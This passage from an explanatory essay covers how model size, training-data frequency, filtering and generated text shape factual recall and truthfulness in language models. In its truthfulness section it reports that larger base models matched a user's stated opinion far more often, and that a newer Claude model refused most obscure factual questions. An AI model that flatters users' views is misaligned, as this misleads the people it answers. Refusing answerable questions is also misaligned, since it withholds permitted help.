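A larger network also gains less by replacing a catalogue with a theory. In the earlier example with 5,000 questions, the theory took 19,155 fewer bits than the catalogue. The saving is the same in a larger network, but with ten times the capacity, each freed bit lowers the average loss by only about a nineteenth as much, so keeping the catalogue makes the loss only slightly higher. Song and Ye's results are consistent with this, since their larger transformers memorised answers before they learned the rule. Greater size also does not seem to help a model favour a true rule over an equally short false one, since Krestnikov found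 no such preference at any of four sizes up to 86 million parameters.

The theory keeps one advantage at every size, which is that it answers questions the text never raises.

### When both grow together

Developers usually enlarge the training text along with the model. The threshold is a share of the text, so the number of mentions a fact needs is that share times the length of the text. Gu and colleagues don't combine the two kinds of growth. The following calculation is an extension of their formula, not one of their results. If the text grows in proportion to capacity M, then

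mentions needed ∝ M^(−(α+1)) × M = M^(−α).

The predicted exponent of 1.283 gives α = 0.283, so growing the model and the training set tenfold each lowers the number of mentions a fact needs by a factor of 10^0.283, or about 1.9. The observed exponent of 1.152 gives α = 0.152 and a factor of about 1.4. The table starts with a fact that needs 1,000 mentions.

| Capacity and text | Mentions needed (predicted exponent) | Mentions needed (observed exponent) |
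|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 times | 521 | 705 |
| 100 times | 272 | 497 |
| 1,000 times | 142 | 350 |

When only capacity grew, a tenfold increase cut the 1,000 mentions to between 52 and 70. When capacity and the training set grow together, Pan and colleagues' estimates of how quickly facts become rarer give a somewhat larger factor, between 2.2 and 3.2.

The slow improvement applies to facts with a fixed supply of documents, such as the opening date of a footbridge. Once a collection contains every page about the bridge, adding other text only reduces those pages' share of the total. Growth helps more with facts that people keep writing about. If the text becomes ten times as long and mentions the capital of France ten times as often, that fact's share stays the same and it gets the full benefit of the lower threshold.

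Training text can also grow faster than the model. Developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) uses 600 tokens per parameter for one of its projections, following DeepSeek V4. For a model of fixed size, going from 20 to 600 makes the text 30 times as long, so a fact needs 30 times as many mentions to keep the same share of the text.

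All this assumes that the new text has the same mix of patterns as the old, and the observed exponent comes from synthetic biographies. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than the exact factors.

### Recall depends on size

Li's probes give the best evidence on how recall changes across released models. Li sorted the 1,400 questions by obscurity, using six models of increasing size, from one with half a billion parameters up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question went into the tier of the smallest model that could answer it, and questions that none of them could answer went into a seventh tier.

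Across 93 open models, the logarithm of the parameter count explained 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.910). Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points. The gain was 30 points on the fourth tier but only 7 on the first, where most models already did well, and 2 on the seventh, where most still did poorly. This is roughly what we would expect if the threshold frequency falls as models grow. Five of the six sorting models were also among the 93, which could inflate the fit, but predicting each model's accuracy from the other 92 gave almost the same R².

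Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Among these, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better (R² = 0.67) than the number active for each token (R² = 0.41), as expected if facts are spread over all the experts. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) checked the first version of the study in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and think the gap looks larger than it is, because the active counts fall within a narrow range. Estimates of a model's size were typically off by a factor of 1.69 with active parameters and 1.49 with total parameters.

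Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by only 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33).

Sturb and LawrenceC found serious problems in the first version. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and the code raised the scores of weak models, contrary to the paper's description. Correcting both cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism and revised the scoring and the questions. The estimates for closed models are still very rough, but the trend over time stayed flat in every variation that Sturb and LawrenceC tried.

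### Reasoning got cheaper and recall did not

Over the same years, models became much better at reasoning for their size. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) uses five common benchmarks to estimate that the best open models' capability per parameter doubles about every 3.3 months. Sturb and LawrenceC doubt the precision of this figure, partly because it relies on a reference family of very small models. Li calculates that accuracy on the probes would have risen by about 1.3 points a month if recall had improved at a similar rate.

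Li also compared published benchmark scores while holding model size constant. Scores rose by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and by 0.03 points a month on SimpleQA, which asks for isolated facts. Only ten models had usable SimpleQA scores, and developers choose which results to publish, but the contrast is large.

A better training method can help a model with derivable facts by finding a shorter form of a rule or teaching the model to apply the rules it has. But no method can store arbitrary facts, such as random dates, in fewer bits than they contain. (Weights could still hold more bits each than they do now, but Li's results show no sign of that.) Small models should therefore keep improving on questions they can work out, while their knowledge of obscure names and dates stays limited by their size.

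Much of the improvement on benchmarks may come from training after pretraining, which teaches models to reason step by step before they answer, so the gains aren't evidence that pretraining alone now produces truer theories. Step-by-step reasoning did little for recall. Across 30 pairs of models with and without it, it raised accuracy on Li's probes by an average of 2.3 points and did not help on the hardest tier.

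### Are larger models more truthful?

For a while, larger models seemed less truthful. In 2021 Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. According to the summary in *Think Before You Lie* (2026), GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than GPT-Neo, with 125 million. We would expect this from the example of the 1,000 errors, since the larger model has learned more of the misconceptions and the questions are chosen to bring them out.

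Later models mostly show the opposite trend. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) tested Qwen2.5 base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to be chatbots. Each TruthfulQA question offered one true and one false answer. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, chose the false answer 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The largest, with 72 billion, chose it 12% of the time.

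Canale did not check whether the models had seen TruthfulQA's questions in training, and the benchmark had been public for years by then. A model that has memorised the answers can do well without a theory. The models also differed in ways other than size.

The same models also agreed with users more often as they grew. When a prompt gave a user's opinion before asking a question, the share of answers that matched the opinion rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, mostly on political questions. Both trends make sense for a text predictor, because as it grows it gets better at identifying both the true answer and what the person in the prompt would say.

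Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, tries to reconcile the old and new results by comparing 63 base models from 16 families. In most families, TruthfulQA scores fell with size among the smaller models and rose with size among the larger ones. Amin puts the turning point at 0.12 billion parameters for OPT, about 3.5 billion for Pythia and 7 billion for Falcon. These figures are imprecise; the interval for Pythia runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion. Across all eight Pythia models, the largest of which has 12 billion parameters, TruthfulQA scores fell almost exactly in step with gains on a test of common sense, which leaves little room for a recovery. In the OLMo family, the TruthfulQA score stayed at 31.1% between 1 and 7 billion parameters.

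The Phi and Qwen3 families, whose developers selected their training data more heavily, showed no decline at any size tested. If the selection is the cause, the early decline was partly due to web text and not only to capacity. Amin could not separate the effect of the data from the effects of other changes in training.

A threshold account can explain why truthfulness might fall and then rise as models grow. A small model can store a popular misconception, but not the rarer correction or the cues that show when a careful author would give it. A larger model can store all three. This explanation is only plausible, because nobody in these studies counted how often each misconception and correction appeared in the training text.

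Later training changes which of the stored answers a model gives. Canale trained small sets of extra weights to bring the Qwen2.5 models' false answers down to 10%, using some categories of misconception for training and others for testing. A model ten times larger needed less than a tenth as many examples, partly because larger models began closer to the target. When the goal was instead to halve each model's error rate, the larger model still needed only a little over a third as many examples, though this estimate is uncertain.

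The test categories were new, so the extra training can't have supplied most of the true answers. The models had probably learned them in pretraining. Some of the gain may also come from practice with the two-choice format. A prompt can have a similar effect. Canale's review of earlier work includes a study in which larger models did better on TruthfulQA once the prompt described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

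Later training can also hide information a model has stored. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% on Li's probes, compared with 72.6% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the fifth tier, the newer model declined to answer 85% of the questions and the older one 15%, and Li counts refusals as wrong answers. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) adds that training on human feedback concentrates on common topics and can suppress rare details. A fall in recall between two generations is therefore weak evidence that the newer model stores less.

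### Changing the frequencies on purpose

The calculations above treat the frequencies in the training text as given, but developers change them by filtering out some documents and generating new ones.

Strict filtering of the training data can help a model learn a fact as much as making the model much larger. The DCLM-Baseline filter kept 2.1% of the tokens in a sample of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. If the filter keeps every mention of a fact, that fact's share of the text rises about 48-fold. A fact that appears only on discarded pages is lost from the training set.

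Mohri and colleagues tested whether large models need such filters. They trained networks on 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of the same text, then measured the loss on cleaner text. Networks with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions than on the raw text. At 330 million parameters and above, with enough passes through the data, networks trained on the raw text did better than those trained on any filtered version. The 330-million-parameter network improved even when pages with their words in random order were added to its training data. It seems that a network with enough capacity can learn something from junk text without the junk interfering with what it learns from other text.

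Filters are still useful. For a full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that text put through RefinedWeb, the second strictest of the five filters, gives a lower loss than raw text for the same computing budget until training reaches about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Raw text would do better beyond that point, which is some 2,000 times the largest training run they cite.

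Falsehood is also different from junk. Mohri and colleagues expect a model of any size to learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if it reads this often enough. They argue that such text is rare. To check, they searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model classify them. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. In every subject, supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to 1. At such ratios, frequency alone is enough to favor the correct answer. But the check was small, and exam questions are a poor place to look for popular misconceptions.

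Quality filters do not select directly for truth either, so a well-written page with a false claim could easily pass. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) attributes the benefits of common quality filters more to the bad text they remove than to how closely the remaining text resembles a set of good examples.

Generated text gives developers finer control over training data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a set of 486 billion tokens that a language model produced by rephrasing web pages. Rephrasing raises the number of mentions without adding new questions, so by the break-even arithmetic it should help with arbitrary facts more than with theories. The variety of wording also matters. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that simply continuing to train a model on a small collection of documents works poorly, and proposes generating a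 larger and more diverse collection from them.

Other methods control which material is repeated. *AFCS* (2026) extracts individual facts from the source documents, then assigns each fact a number of attempts at generating text, so developers can control how often each one appears. The method in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) rewards rewrites that stay faithful to the source and cover what the current model has yet to learn. This makes rare material more frequent, but a faithful rewrite of a false page also repeats the falsehood.

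Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) found in *Cram Less to Fit More* that removing facts from the training data can also help a model memorise more of them in total. In the summary of a conference talk on this work, Talwar explains that when the facts in the text contain more information than the model can hold, it stores less than its capacity would allow, and that very uneven frequencies make this worse. Their pruning method limits the number of facts and evens out how often they appear, using only the training loss to decide what to keep. Gu and colleagues got a similar benefit by discarding biographies at random.

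Generated text could favour true theories more directly if it contained new questions instead of restating old facts. A program can instantly write 1,715 different multiplication problems with correct answers, and the procedure for long multiplication then takes fewer bits than a list of the answers. In subjects where no program can check the answers, a language model has to write them. Its mistakes will probably be less scattered than those of thousands of separate authors, because a model that has learned a false rule will apply it throughout the text it generates. Some developers may soon rely entirely on generated text, since *It's All Training* (2026) presents a fully synthetic training recipe. The coherent errors of one model would then replace the random errors of many people, and Krestnikov's networks could not distinguish coherent errors from the truth.
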